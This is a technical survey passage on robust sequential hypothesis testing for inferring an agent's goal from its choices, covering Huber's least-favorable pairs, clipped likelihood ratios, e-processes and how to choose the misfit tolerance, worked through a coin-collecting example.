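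The theory of active sequential testing, which began with Herman Chernoff in 1959, depends on the predicted growth rates in the table. *Tradeoffs among Action Taking Policies Matter in Active Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Wang, 2024) shows that the best achievable error probabilities shrink exponentially, at rates that are sums of KL divergences weighted by how often the observer makes each query. It assumes that the observer knows every distribution and that samples are independent once the queries are fixed. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) makes the same assumptions. If the model is wrong, the same weighting applies to the actual drifts, and the drifts of the most heavily weighted queries may have the wrong sign.

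### Experiments with adaptive designs and wrong models

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in Bayesian experimental design, where an experimenter picks each query to maximize the expected information about unknown parameters. The experimenter uses the model both to choose the query and to interpret the answer. These studies measure errors of prediction or estimation rather than wrong rejections, so they are only indirect evidence about goal tests.

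*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment to a goal test. Simulated people chose whether to accept gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The experimenter selected from 200 gambles, assumed that the people maximized expected utility, and judged the fitted model by how well it predicted choices on all 200. When the assumption was correct, adaptive and random selection ended with nearly equal accuracy, but adaptive selection reached it sooner. When the people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which better describes real choices between gambles, adaptive selection led to systematically worse predictions than random selection. The harm generally increased with the misfit.

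Unrepresentative queries do harm only when the model is wrong. A straight line fitted to one part of a curve can describe that part well and the rest badly. If the experimenter fits the right kind of curve, data from one part are enough to predict the rest.

In a regression version of the experiment, adaptive selection was no longer at a disadvantage when the model assumed ten times as much noise. Sloman and colleagues then kept the queries that the original model had chosen and changed only the model used to interpret the answers. The improvement was nearly the same, so it came almost entirely from more cautious inference rather than better queries.

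In the coin test, assuming more noise would mean lowering the coin probability for A on jump levels, for example from 0.9 to 0.75. This changes the drift for the very clumsy agent from +0.23 to −0.03. But the risk of wrong rejection is still about 70%, and the test needs about 11 levels instead of four to reject when the agent follows the model for B.

### Mixing queries and keeping separate records

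Sloman and colleagues also recommend adding exploratory trials. In the coin example, choosing jump and corridor levels with equal probability still leaves an average drift of +0.02, and the drift becomes negative only when more than 56% of the levels are corridor levels. Even with 80% corridor levels, the risk of wrongly rejecting the very clumsy agent's goal is between 24% and 41%, because the remaining jump levels still contribute large factors to the product at random.

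Requiring separate evidence from each kind of level gives better protection. Suppose the observer rejects A only if the likelihood ratio reaches 20 on jump levels and, separately, on corridor levels. The policy model is right for corridor levels, so if A is true, the ratio reaches 20 there with a probability of at most 5%, and the probability of rejecting A is therefore also at most 5%. This guarantee holds as long as the model fits at least one kind of level, even if the observer doesn't know which. However, the test takes longer. For an agent that follows the model for B, it would need about four jump levels and 16 corridor levels, or slightly more with overshoot.

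Separate records can also show where the model is wrong. Bortolato kept one for each treatment in a version of the insulin trial where participants on two of the five dosing strategies ate a bedtime snack that the simulator left out. After a correction for testing several strategies, the monitor identified one of the two in 99% of trials and the other in 64%. The second was harder to detect because the trial usually dropped it after about ten participant-days. An observer who adapts the queries should therefore reserve a minimum share of them for each kind, as the language-model audit did.

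### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Some recent methods account for possible misfit when choosing queries. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats design as a game against an adversary who may replace the assumed distribution with any other within a set KL divergence. As part of the best response, the experimenter updates cautiously, raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. This is the same kind of operation as using the power 1/5 for the agent that repeats its decisions.

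In one simulation by Abdulsamad and colleagues, the experimenter compared the success rates of two groups. Each group's rate varied randomly around its true value from one experiment to the next, so outcomes within a group were correlated. With ordinary updating, the experimenter was severely overconfident, and optimized designs had a typical error of 0.106, compared with 0.109 for random ones. At α = 0.115, the error of the optimized design fell to 0.071. It rose again at the smallest α, because overly cautious updating discards useful data. They describe α as a subjective choice the experimenter must make before seeing data.

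Raising the evidence to a power multiplies the log evidence by a positive number, which cannot change the direction of its drift. On jump levels, the evidence against the very clumsy agent's goal therefore still grows, but more slowly.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, tested raising the likelihood to a power, and other replacements for the likelihood, on four tasks. In one, the experimenter inferred an agent's preferences from ten choices between two baskets of goods. A power of 0.6 gave low error whether the model was correct, some of the data were outliers, or the assumed noise was wrong. In a drug-concentration task, results with a power of 0.2 worsened as misfitting data accumulated. Their methods also learned more slowly than the standard design on that task when the model was correct.

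*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) keeps ordinary Bayesian updating and changes only the choice of queries. Its rule, R-IDeA, multiplies a query's expected information by two terms. One favors queries that resemble the situations in which the experimenter will use the model. The other favors queries where new data are likely to offset the model's built-in error. In three simulated tasks with wrong models, R-IDeA predicted better than random selection and standard adaptive design. But in two of them its queries were less representative than those of any other method, so resemblance to the target situations cannot explain its success there.

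The ranking of methods depends on how the model is wrong. In one case, Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve. In another, Barlas and colleagues tried R-IDeA on the drug-concentration task with outliers and incorrectly modeled noise, and its errors were much larger than those of the other methods. An observer who does not know how a policy model is wrong therefore has little basis for choosing a method.

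A robust design can also use the entire record so far to choose each treatment. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this while estimating the effect of a new policy with a linear model that may be wrong. It splits the squared error into random variation and bias from misfit, bounds the bias for all departures from the model up to a stated size, and assigns each treatment to keep the total bound small. An extended version handles carryover, where earlier treatments affect later outcomes. The bound depends on the stated size of the misfit and on a list of shapes the misfit may take.

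Several of these methods thus require the experimenter to say in advance how wrong the model may be. The review *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) lists as unsolved how to choose the size of the set of allowed distributions, and how to relate it to what the experimenter knows about the misfit.

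## Huber's robust sequential test and least-favorable distributions

A robust sequential test replaces each policy model with a set of distributions close to it and keeps its error rate for every distribution in that set. The observer states in advance how far an agent's behavior may depart from the model. In the coin test, a tolerance of 0.1 covers the mildly clumsy agent, which takes 80% of the coins where the model for A predicts 90%. The chance that the test ever rejects this agent's goal falls from about 19% to below 4%. But the test then takes about eight levels instead of four to reject A when the agent follows the model for B.

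The idea comes from Peter Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965). Huber pointed out that a single factor close to zero or infinity can upset a likelihood ratio, however many other observations point the other way. He wanted a test in which a few bad observations could never outweigh the rest. He also remarked that such observations might be a prime source of information for improving the model. Likewise, in a goal test, an agent's strangest choices may show what the policy model lacks, even if they should not decide which goal the test attributes to the agent.

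### Two ways to widen a policy model

Huber studied two kinds of set around a model P. The first is the contamination set, which contains every mixture

(1 − ε)P + εH,

where H can be any distribution at all. An agent in this set follows the model in a share 1 − ε of its choices and may do anything in the rest. The second is the total variation set, which contains every distribution within total variation distance ε of P.

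The total variation set is larger than the contamination set. Under contamination, each outcome keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its original probability, so a rare action can become more common but cannot disappear. Total variation has no such lower bound, so an action that is rare enough can disappear. With ε = 0.1, the sets contain the following coin probabilities.

| Set | Around the model for A | Around the model for B |
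|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Total variation | 0.80 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

The mildly clumsy agent lies on the edge of the total variation set and just outside the contamination set. An agent that never misses a coin is also outside the contamination set, because the model for A predicts exits in 10% of levels and every distribution in that set has exits in at least 9%. Contamination describes occasional lapses or recording errors well. Total variation suits a policy model that may be wrong in either direction, so the coin examples below use it unless they mention contamination.

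The tolerance ε must be below half the total variation distance between the two models. That distance is 0.5 in the coin test, so ε must be less than 0.25. At 0.25 the two sets meet at a coin probability of 0.65. An agent with that probability would count as both a coin collector and an exit seeker, and no number of choices could show which goal it has. Contamination sets are smaller and don't meet until ε reaches one third.

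This condition limits what a robust test can do when two goals produce similar behavior. If coins lay so close to the route that an exit seeker took 70% of them, the models would be only 0.2 apart and the tolerance would have to be less than 0.1. A tolerance that small would not cover the mildly clumsy agent.

### Building the least-favorable pair

A least-favorable pair is the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. In the coin test, these are the coin collector that takes the fewest coins its set allows, 80%, and the exit seeker that takes the most, 50%. The likelihood ratio of this exit seeker to this collector is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a coin and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an exit, instead of 4/9 and 6.

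With more than two outcomes the construction needs formulas, which Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, set out for both kinds of set. Write R(x) = p_B(x)/p_A(x) for the original ratio, and choose two constants c′ < 1 < c″. Call an outcome low if R(x) is below c′ and high if it is above c″. For total variation, the pair a* and b* is

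a*(x) = (p_A(x) + p_B(x))/(1 + c),

b*(x) = c × (p_A(x) + p_B(x))/(1 + c),

where c stands for c′ on low outcomes and for c″ on high ones. On all outcomes in between, a* equals p_A and b* equals p_B.

Two normalizing equations determine the constants:

(P_B(high) − c″ P_A(high))/(1 + c″) = ε,

(c′ P_A(low) − P_B(low))/(1 + c′) = ε.

The left side of the first equation is the probability that a* adds to the high outcomes, and the left side of the second is the probability that it takes from the low ones. So a* moves exactly ε from the outcomes that best support A to those that best support B, and b* moves the same amount in the opposite direction. In the coin test the equations become

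(0.6 − 0.1c″)/(1 + c″) = 0.1 and (0.9c′ − 0.4)/(1 + c′) = 0.1,

with the solutions c″ = 2.5 and c′ = 0.625.

The contamination pair follows the same plan. It shrinks each model by the factor 1 − ε and spends the spare probability where it causes most confusion:

- a*(x) is (1 − ε)p_A(x) where R(x) < c″, and (1 − ε)p_B(x)/c″ elsewhere.
- b*(x) is (1 − ε)p_B(x) where R(x) > c′, and c′(1 − ε)p_A(x) elsewhere.

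Here the constants make each distribution sum to one:

(1 − ε)[P_A(R < c″) + P_B(R ≥ c″)/c″] = 1,

(1 − ε)[P_B(R > c′) + c′ P_A(R ≤ c′)] = 1.

For ε = 0.1 this gives coin probabilities of 0.81 and 0.46, and factors of 0.568 for a coin and 2.84 for an exit.

Dividing b* by a* gives the same kind of result in both cases. The ratio is c′ on low outcomes, c″ on high ones, and the original R(x) in between. In other words, it is the original likelihood ratio clipped at two constants:

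b*(x)/a*(x) = max(c′, min(c″, R(x))).

### What clipping does to rare outcomes

With only two outcomes, clipping just shrinks both factors. It helps most when some outcomes are rare. Suppose the observer also records timeouts, levels in which the agent stands still until time runs out.

| Outcome | Model for A | Model for B | Original factor | Factor at ε = 0.01 | Factor at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
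| Coin | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.625 |
| Exit | 0.099 | 0.5 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 2.5 |
| Timeout | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 | 8.2 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary test, a timeout in the first or second level is enough to reject A. An agent that wants coins might get the coin in 80% of levels, head for the exit in 9.9% and freeze in the other 10.1%. Its total variation distance from the model for A is 0.1, the same as that of the mildly clumsy agent, but freezing has almost no probability under the model. Wald's root for this agent is 0.016, and the ordinary test rejects its goal with a probability between 89% and 95%.

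At a tolerance of 0.1, timeouts and exits both have a factor of 2.5, so only the share of coins matters and the risk is again below 4%. At a tolerance of 0.01, clipping reduces the timeout's factor from 100 to 8.2 and does not change the factor for an ordinary exit.

Clipping also weakens some valid evidence. An agent that follows the model for B freezes in a tenth of levels, and without clipping each of those timeouts would be strong evidence for the right conclusion. Clipping reduces the growth rate for this agent from 0.95 per level to 0.36.

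### Why this pair gives the worst error

Comparing two agents shows why the coin probability of 0.8 is the worst case in A's set. The first agent takes 80% of the coins and the second takes 88%. Both can be simulated with the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each level. The first agent heads for the exit if the number is below 0.2, and the second if it is below 0.12. The first therefore heads for the exit whenever the second does, so its likelihood ratio is always at least as high. If the observer rejects the second agent's goal, the observer also rejects the first agent's, at the same level or earlier.

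Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance, and it holds for any number of outcomes. For any value t between the two constants, no distribution in A's set makes the clipped ratio more likely to be at least t than a* does. Each step of the log ratio therefore tends to be largest under a*. The same matching of random draws shows that this is also true of sums of steps, and therefore of the chance of crossing a threshold. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that b* gives the highest chance of wrongly accepting A.

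Huber used the clipped ratio in fixed-sample tests and in Wald's two-sided test. Because the least-favorable pair, a* and b*, attains the worst case for both kinds of error at once, the robust problem reduces to an ordinary test between them. For any thresholds the observer chooses, the error rates of that test are the worst rates over the two sets.

Such a pair does not exist for every way of widening a model. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found a general condition. For each event S, let v(S) be the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives to it. A least-favorable pair exists if v is what they call a 2-alternating capacity, which requires

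v(S or T) + v(S and T) ≤ v(S) + v(T)

for all events S and T. They also show that the condition is in a certain sense necessary. For a contamination set, v(S) is (1 − ε)P(S) + ε for every possible event, and for a total variation set it is P(S) + ε, capped at one. Both satisfy the inequality.

The pair of distributions that maximizes the error rates need not maximize the expected number of observations. According to Saha and Ramdas, Quang proved in 1985 that, under regularity conditions, Huber's pair is also least favorable for the expected number of observations in the limit as ε shrinks and the two models move closer together.

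### An anytime-valid version

Huber's paper does not say how to choose the thresholds for a stated error rate, as Saha and Ramdas note. They fill this gap by turning the clipped ratio into an e-process. Write π(x) for the clipped ratio. Their factor for each observation is

E(x) = π(x) / (E_A[π] + (c″ − c′)ε),

where E_A[π] is the mean of the clipped ratio under the original model for A. The rest of the one-sided test stays the same.

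The proof that E(x) has mean at most one rests on a property of total variation. Suppose the agent's real distribution Q differs from the model by moving a probability of at most ε from some outcomes to others. Each unit of probability moved can raise the mean of π by no more than c″ − c′, since π never leaves the range between the constants. Therefore

E_Q[π] ≤ E_A[π] + (c″ − c′)ε.

The right side is the denominator of the factor, so the mean of E(x) is at most one for every Q in the set. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%. Without clipping, this proof would fail if the model for A gave any outcome a probability near zero, because the range of the ratio would have no useful upper limit.

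Saha and Ramdas take their constants from the contamination pair but guarantee validity over the larger total variation set, so they divide by a denominator that corrects for the mismatch. In the coin test, the contamination factors are 0.568 and 2.84. Their mean under the model for A is 0.795, and adding (2.84 − 0.568) × 0.1 = 0.227 gives a denominator of 1.023. Dividing by it gives final factors of 0.555 and 2.78, whose mean for the mildly clumsy agent is exactly one. If the observer starts from the total variation pair instead, the denominator is 0.8125 + 0.1875 = 1, so the factors stay at 0.625 and 2.5. The remaining coin calculations use this simpler version.

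### Departures that change with the past

The proof concerns one choice at a time, given everything that came before. The agent can therefore depart from the model differently at each level, depending on the whole history, as long as each conditional distribution stays within ε of the model. Saha and Ramdas call this adaptive contamination. For example, an agent might take every coin while the evidence against A is low and only 80% of them once the evidence is high. The chance of wrongly rejecting its goal is still at most 5%, even though its errors come when they are most likely to cause a rejection.

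The robust test's error guarantee does not cover agents that repeat the same choice over long stretches. Once the agent that decides only at every fifth level has chosen the exit, its probability of going for the coin is zero on the next four levels, which is 0.9 away from the model. In a tenth of all runs it starts with five exits, and four in a row are enough to reject because they raise the robust ratio to 39. The risk of wrong rejection is therefore still above 10%. If the observer can choose the levels, the tolerance must also hold separately for each kind of level, since an agent within 0.1 of the model on average may be much further away on jumps.

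The robust factor also fixes the test with a learned rival, which would otherwise eventually reject the mildly clumsy agent's goal. Saha and Ramdas let the observer estimate the rival from past choices and compute new clipping constants before each observation. If the estimated rival is so close to the model for A that the constants would cross, the factor for that level is set to 1. For the mildly clumsy agent, the estimate settles near a coin probability of 0.8, only 0.1 from the model, so the observer stops betting. The factors from earlier bets, made while the estimate was poor, also had a mean of at most 1. The 5% limit therefore holds however long the test runs, and the observer can still gain evidence against agents well outside the tolerance.

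A goal may also have several policy models, such as one for each plausible value of β. Saha and Ramdas build the clipped ratio from the member of the null that is closest to the rival in KL divergence, and use the largest mean over all members in the denominator. If the observer thinks that a coin collector takes between 85% and 95% of the coins, the member closest to the exit seeker is the one that takes 85%. A tolerance of 0.05 around that member also covers the mildly clumsy agent.

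### The price of protection in the coin test

The next table compares the ordinary one-sided test with the robust one at a tolerance of 0.1, for the three agents that want coins.

| Agent | Coin probability | Chance of ever rejecting A, ordinary test | Chance of ever rejecting A, robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 0.9 | 2.3% | at most 0.2% |
| Mildly clumsy | 0.8 | about 19% | about 3.6% |
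| Very clumsy | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |

The very clumsy agent lies outside the tolerance, and the robust ratio still drifts toward the wrong goal, although more slowly. Rejection takes about 35 levels instead of 13, according to the drift calculation. Clipping reduces the weight of each exit, so the coin probability at which the drift changes sign falls from 0.688 to 0.661, closer to the midpoint between the models.

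Evidence grows more slowly in the robust test. For an agent that follows the model for B, the log evidence against A grows by 0.4 × ln 0.625 + 0.6 × ln 2.5 = 0.36 per level, compared with 0.75 in the ordinary test. Reaching ln 20 therefore takes about eight levels instead of four, and overshoot adds at most two or three more. Raising the ordinary test's threshold to about 900 would also protect the mildly clumsy agent, but the test would then take about nine levels. This approach is impractical for the agent that freezes, because its Wald's root is so close to zero that the required threshold would be enormous.

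The cost rises steeply as the tolerance approaches its limit of 0.25. The times in this table leave out overshoot.

| Tolerance ε | Lowest coin probability covered for A | Coin and exit factors | Levels to reject A if the agent follows B's model | Levels for the hardest agent in B's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.44 and 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.53 and 3.67 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.625 and 2.5 | 8 | 13 |
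| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.73 and 1.8 | 13 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.86 and 1.33 | 27 | 133 |

### A bound on the growth rate

Saha and Ramdas prove a lower bound on the growth rate for the hardest agent in the rival's set. With a* and b* now standing for the contamination pair, the rate is at least

D(b*‖a*) − 2ε(ln c″ − ln c′) − ln(1 + 2ε(c″ − c′)).

No robust test over the contamination sets can guarantee a faster rate of evidence growth than the first term. A test that is valid for A's whole set is also valid for a* alone, and no valid test of a* can gain evidence faster than D(b*‖a*) when the data come from b*. The other two terms account for the rest of B's set and the denominator.

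As ε goes to zero, the constants approach the extremes of the original ratio, the correction terms vanish, and the growth rate tends to the KL divergence of the model for B from the model for A. This limit is 0.75, the growth rate of the ordinary test, so a very small tolerance hardly reduces the growth rate.

The bound is loose for moderate tolerances. In the coin test at ε = 0.1, it is −0.39, which does not guarantee growth, while the actual growth rate for the hardest agent is 0.217. The bound is positive only when ε is below about 0.05. At ε = 0.01, it is 0.54 and the actual rate is 0.67.

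Saha and Ramdas also give a simpler bound on the shortfall from the best possible rate, which depends only on ε. This bound tends to ln 3, or about 1.1, as ε shrinks. That is larger than the coin test's entire growth rate, so the bound is uninformative for that test.

They leave open whether their test already has the best possible rate. In the coin example it falls slightly short. The version built from the contamination constants reaches a rate of 0.217 against the hardest exit seeker, while the total variation pair reaches 0.223, the highest rate possible for sets of that kind.

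### Simulations with Cauchy contamination

Saha and Ramdas tried the tests on simulated data with outliers. The observations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean was 0 under the null and 1 under the rival. They replaced a share ε of the data with draws from a Cauchy distribution centered at −1 with a scale of 10, so half of those draws land more than 10 units from the center. A single observation of 10 multiplies the ordinary likelihood ratio by e^9.5, or about 13,000. Clipping limits the factor from any one observation to about 4.9 when ε = 0.01.

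When the uncontaminated part of the data followed the null hypothesis and ε was 0.01, the robust evidence did not grow, while the ordinary ratio fluctuated widely. When it followed the rival hypothesis, the robust evidence grew steadily at contamination levels of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and faster at the lower levels. A version that estimated the rival's mean from the median of past observations did almost as well as one given the true mean. On clean data the robust test was slower than the ordinary one, but less so at smaller tolerances. In tests with 5, 10 and 15 measurements per observation and 10% contamination, the robust evidence again grew steadily, while the ordinary ratio did not.

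The one-measurement results are averages of ten runs each, which is far too few to check a 5% error rate. A test with a true error rate of 25% would produce no wrong rejections in ten runs about 6% of the time. The error guarantee comes from the proof, and the simulations mainly show that the test keeps its power. In the contaminated runs, Saha and Ramdas gave the test the true value of ε, which an observer of a real agent would not know.

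### How many observations robust testing needs

Vallinayagam and colleagues ask how the required number of observations depends on the type and amount of contamination. They study tests with a fixed sample size and define the sample complexity as the smallest number of observations for which the two worst-case error rates add up to at most 10%. Up to a constant factor, it equals one divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the least-favorable pair,

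H²(a*, b*) = Σ (√a*(x) − √b*(x))².

In the coin test, H² is 0.31 for the original models and 0.10 for the least-favorable pair at a tolerance of 0.1. By this measure the robust test needs about three times as many observations, which is consistent with the 13 levels the sequential test takes against the hardest exit seeker.

They also work out the least-favorable pair for a third kind of set, subtractive contamination, in which no outcome's probability rises by more than a factor of 1 + ε. Such data arise when observations are lost selectively, for example when a faulty log drops some of the levels in which the agent took the coin. With ε = 0.1, up to one observation in eleven may be missing, and the recorded coin probability for an agent that fits the model for A can be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.99.

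The three kinds of contamination are about equally harmful once the observer rescales ε. Up to constant factors, a total variation tolerance of ε requires at least as many observations as ordinary contamination at level ε, and no more than ordinary contamination at 2ε. For subtractive contamination, the corresponding multiple is slightly above 2. The length of a test therefore depends more on the size of ε than on the choice of contamination set.

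Vallinayagam and colleagues also consider a stronger adversary, which sees the whole dataset before replacing a share ε of it. The agents in Saha and Ramdas's sequential test have less foresight, since their departures from the model can depend only on the past. Even with the stronger adversary, the required number of observations stays within constant factors of what ordinary contamination requires at a level slightly below or slightly above ε.

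One simple test needs no value of ε at all. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ϵ-Contamination Model*, analyze a rule known as the Scheffé test, which picks out the outcomes that are more probable under one model than under the other and checks whether their observed frequency is closer to the first model's prediction or the second's. In the coin test, the observer counts coins and decides for A if the agent took more than 65% of them. If the models are more than 2ε apart in total variation, the two worst-case error rates under contamination add up to at most

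4 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2)

after n observations. For 100 levels and ε = 0.1, this is 4.4%. The rule itself does not depend on ε, but the guarantee does, and it holds for a sample size fixed in advance.

Huber's constants depend on ε, and Vallinayagam and colleagues find that the sample complexity can be extremely sensitive to it. Their example has two models that differ mainly in one rare outcome, which has a small probability under the first model and never occurs under the second. If this probability is 0.002 and the models otherwise differ by about one percentage point, 1/H² is about 480 with no tolerance, 2,900 at a tolerance of 0.0005 and 15,600 at 0.001. At 0.001, the rare outcome is equally likely under both members of the least-favorable pair, so only the slight differences in the common outcomes can distinguish them.

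The jump grows as the telltale outcome gets rarer, and it can happen even when the two tolerances differ by a vanishingly small fraction. A slight overestimate of ε can thus make a test many times longer than necessary. A slight underestimate can be worse. In the same example, one of the clipped test's two error rates tends to 100% as the data accumulate.

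## Agents outside the tolerance: choosing its size and detecting that no goal model fits

A robust test's error guarantee holds only for agents whose behavior lies within its tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the test still rejects the goal of the very clumsy agent, which takes 60% of the coins, though more slowly than the ordinary test. A tolerance wide enough to cover this agent would make the sets for the two goals overlap. The observer can instead test each goal's set against everything outside it. For the very clumsy agent, these tests eventually reject both sets, correctly indicating that neither policy model describes its behavior.

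### Where the protection ends

The very clumsy agent is 0.3 away from the model for A in total variation distance, so the tolerance must be at least 0.3 to cover it. This is above 0.25, the tolerance at which the two goals' sets meet. At a tolerance of 0.3, A's set contains the coin probabilities from 0.6 to 1, and B's set contains those from 0.1 to 0.7. If a test keeps a 5% error rate over A's whole set, it can reject A at most 5% of the time for an agent in both sets, however long it runs. The same is true of B.

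The 5% limit on rejections also applies to some agents outside the set. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Power-one sequential tests for P against Pᶜ* that it holds for any agent that members of the set approach arbitrarily closely in KL divergence. This is because, over any fixed number of choices, some member of the set behaves almost exactly like the agent, and the test is allowed to reject that member at most 5% of the time.

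The sets overlap because both goals get the same wide tolerance. If the observer gives A a tolerance of 0.3 and B anything below 0.2, the sets do not overlap. Rejecting A then takes about 37 levels when the agent follows the model for B, compared with four in the ordinary test. The observer would also need a reason to think that coin collectors are more erratic than exit seekers.

### Why the agent's choices cannot set the tolerance

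Chen and colleagues note that ε cannot be estimated from the behavior under test when the contamination can take any form. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that 10% of a long series of yes/no observations are yes. The true rate may be 10% with no contamination, or zero with 10% of the observations corrupted. Both processes produce the same data, so an observer who doesn't know which is right needs a confidence interval at least 0.1 wide, whatever the sample size.

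The very clumsy agent behaves exactly like an agent that follows the model for A in two thirds of the levels and heads for the exit in the rest. It also behaves exactly like one that follows the model for B in two thirds of the levels and takes the coin in the rest. Its departure from each model is therefore one third when measured by contamination. When measured by total variation, its departure is 0.3 from the model for A and 0.2 from the model for B. Testing more levels would give a more precise estimate of how often it takes the coin, which is 60% of the time, but would not favor either description.

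Richer observations can help, such as counts of successes in several trials, which Cho and colleagues also study. In a goal test, many fresh copies of the agent could each play 50 levels, and a few copies that behaved strangely would stand out. But clumsiness shared by all the copies would shift every count in the same way and go undetected.

Even when the shape of the data carries information about ε, the observer learns slowly. For normally distributed data with a known ε, the width of the best confidence interval for the mean scales as 1/√n + ε. With an unknown ε, it scales as 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). For a million uncontaminated observations, these rates are 0.001 and 0.27, ignoring constant factors. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that the difficulty also depends critically on whether ε is known when the data have many dimensions.

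An analyst can estimate the size of the misfit with an extra assumption. *Calibrated inference* (2022) shows that if departures from the model are random and symmetric, the analyst can estimate their strength from how much the results vary across different analyses. This assumption suits many small, unrelated disturbances, but not clumsiness, which always lowers the share of coins, or a habit that always favors the same route.

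### Setting the tolerance from outside evidence

The best way to choose ε is probably to measure similar agents whose goals are already known. Suppose the observer measures how far each of 19 known coin collectors departs from the model for A, and sets ε to the largest distance. If the agent under test comes from the same population, the chance that it departs further than all 19 is at most one in 20. Adding the test's 5% risk of error gives a total risk of wrong rejection of at most 10%.

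That calculation treats the 19 distances as exact. A coin rate of 80% measured over 100 levels has a standard error of 0.04, so the observer needs several hundred levels per agent to set ε with much precision. The more serious difficulty is finding agents from the same population as the agent being tested. Nineteen agents trained in one way may all lack a habit that a differently trained agent has.

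We can also use known agents to improve the model at the center of the set. If the coin collectors take between 60% and 90% of the coins, a model with a coin probability of 0.75 and a tolerance of 0.15 covers them all. The exit seekers can have the same tolerance without overlap, since their set ends at 0.55. This protects the very clumsy agent, but rejecting A when the agent is the hardest exit seeker now takes about 580 levels.

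Without such agents, the observer has to rely on expert judgment. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicists do this when they compare particle collisions with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Because the theory's predictions come from imperfect simulators, the physicists use past studies and mathematical approximations to define a set of plausible predictions, and they look for departures from the whole set.

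In the coin test, an expert might be confident that the agent's β in the Boltzmann formula is at least half the value the observer assumed. Halving β lowers the coin probability from 0.9 to 0.75, so this judgment supports a tolerance of 0.15. The judgment covers general imprecision in the agent's choices but does not cover habits or false beliefs.

Statisticians have found it hard to choose the size of the tolerance in other fields too. In *Building and using semiparametric tolerance regions for parametric multinomial models*, Liu and Lindsay (2009) trace the idea of a tolerance zone to a 1954 paper by Hodges and Lehmann, which did not discuss in detail how to choose the zone's size. They also quote Dette and Munk, who called the choice one of the "most difficult tasks" and simply tried three values.

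Liu and Lindsay recommend translating a distance into something easier to judge. One option is the smallest share of the population that the model cannot describe. For the model for A, this share is a ninth of the mildly clumsy agent's choices and a third of the very clumsy agent's. Another option is the number of observations a test needs to detect the difference half the time. A two-sided 5% test of the model for A would need about 35 levels to detect a coin rate of 80% half the time, and about 3,500 to detect a rate of 89%. An observer who plans to watch 50 levels can therefore largely ignore an error of one percentage point.

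### Reporting how much misfit a rejection survives

The observer can also avoid choosing a single ε. Kania and colleagues propose reporting the tolerance factor, which is the largest ε at which the test still rejects. Under mild assumptions, it is a lower confidence bound on the distance between the model and the real distribution. The bound exceeds the true distance only if the test has rejected the set whose radius equals that distance. That set contains the agent, so a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

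Suppose an observer decides in advance to watch 100 levels, and the agent takes the coin in 60 of them. An exact binomial test at the 5% significance level rejects A at every tolerance up to 0.22 and B at every tolerance up to 0.11. A reader who thinks that a coin collector could be 0.25 away from the model can disregard the rejection of A. Even a slight error in the model could overturn a rejection that holds only at zero tolerance.

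These numbers do not identify the goal. The very clumsy agent has a larger tolerance factor for A than for B because its behavior is further from the model for A, even though it wants coins. Reporting the factor shows readers exactly which assumption the conclusion depends on, so they can judge whether it is reasonable.

### Testing a set against everything outside it

Huber's test compares two separate sets using their least-favorable pair. Kania and colleagues point out that this method does not apply when the alternatives surround the null. To find out whether any listed model fits, the observer needs a test that handles such alternatives, because an agent may depart from a model in a direction that no rival goal predicts.

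Such a test exists under broad conditions. Ram and Ramdas prove that if the null set is weakly compact, a single test can control its error rate over the whole set and eventually reject every distribution outside it. A total variation ball is weakly compact when the number of possible actions is finite. Their result assumes that the agent draws its choices independently from one fixed distribution, and their construction is too abstract for practical use.

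Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, give a practical version for total variation balls. They begin with an observer who knows the agent's real distribution U and wants to gain evidence against the ball around a model P as fast as possible. The best factor for outcome i is the ratio U(i)/P(i), clipped between two constants a and b that solve

Σ max(0, a P(i) − U(i)) = aε,

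Σ max(0, U(i) − b P(i)) = bε.

For the very clumsy agent and the model for A, the unclipped ratios are 0.67 for a coin and 4 for an exit. With ε = 0.1, the equations become 0.9a − 0.6 = 0.1a and 0.4 − 0.1b = 0.1b, so a = 0.75 and b = 2. Each coin multiplies the evidence against the ball by 0.75, and each exit doubles it.

These factors are also likelihood ratios between the very clumsy agent, which takes 60% of the coins, and the member of A's ball closest to it in KL divergence, which takes 80%. The factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when the agent takes a coin and 0.4/0.2 = 2 when it doesn't. The mean factor is exactly one under that closest member and lower under every other member of the ball. For the very clumsy agent, the evidence against A's ball therefore grows by 0.105 per level, which is the KL divergence of its behavior from the closest member.

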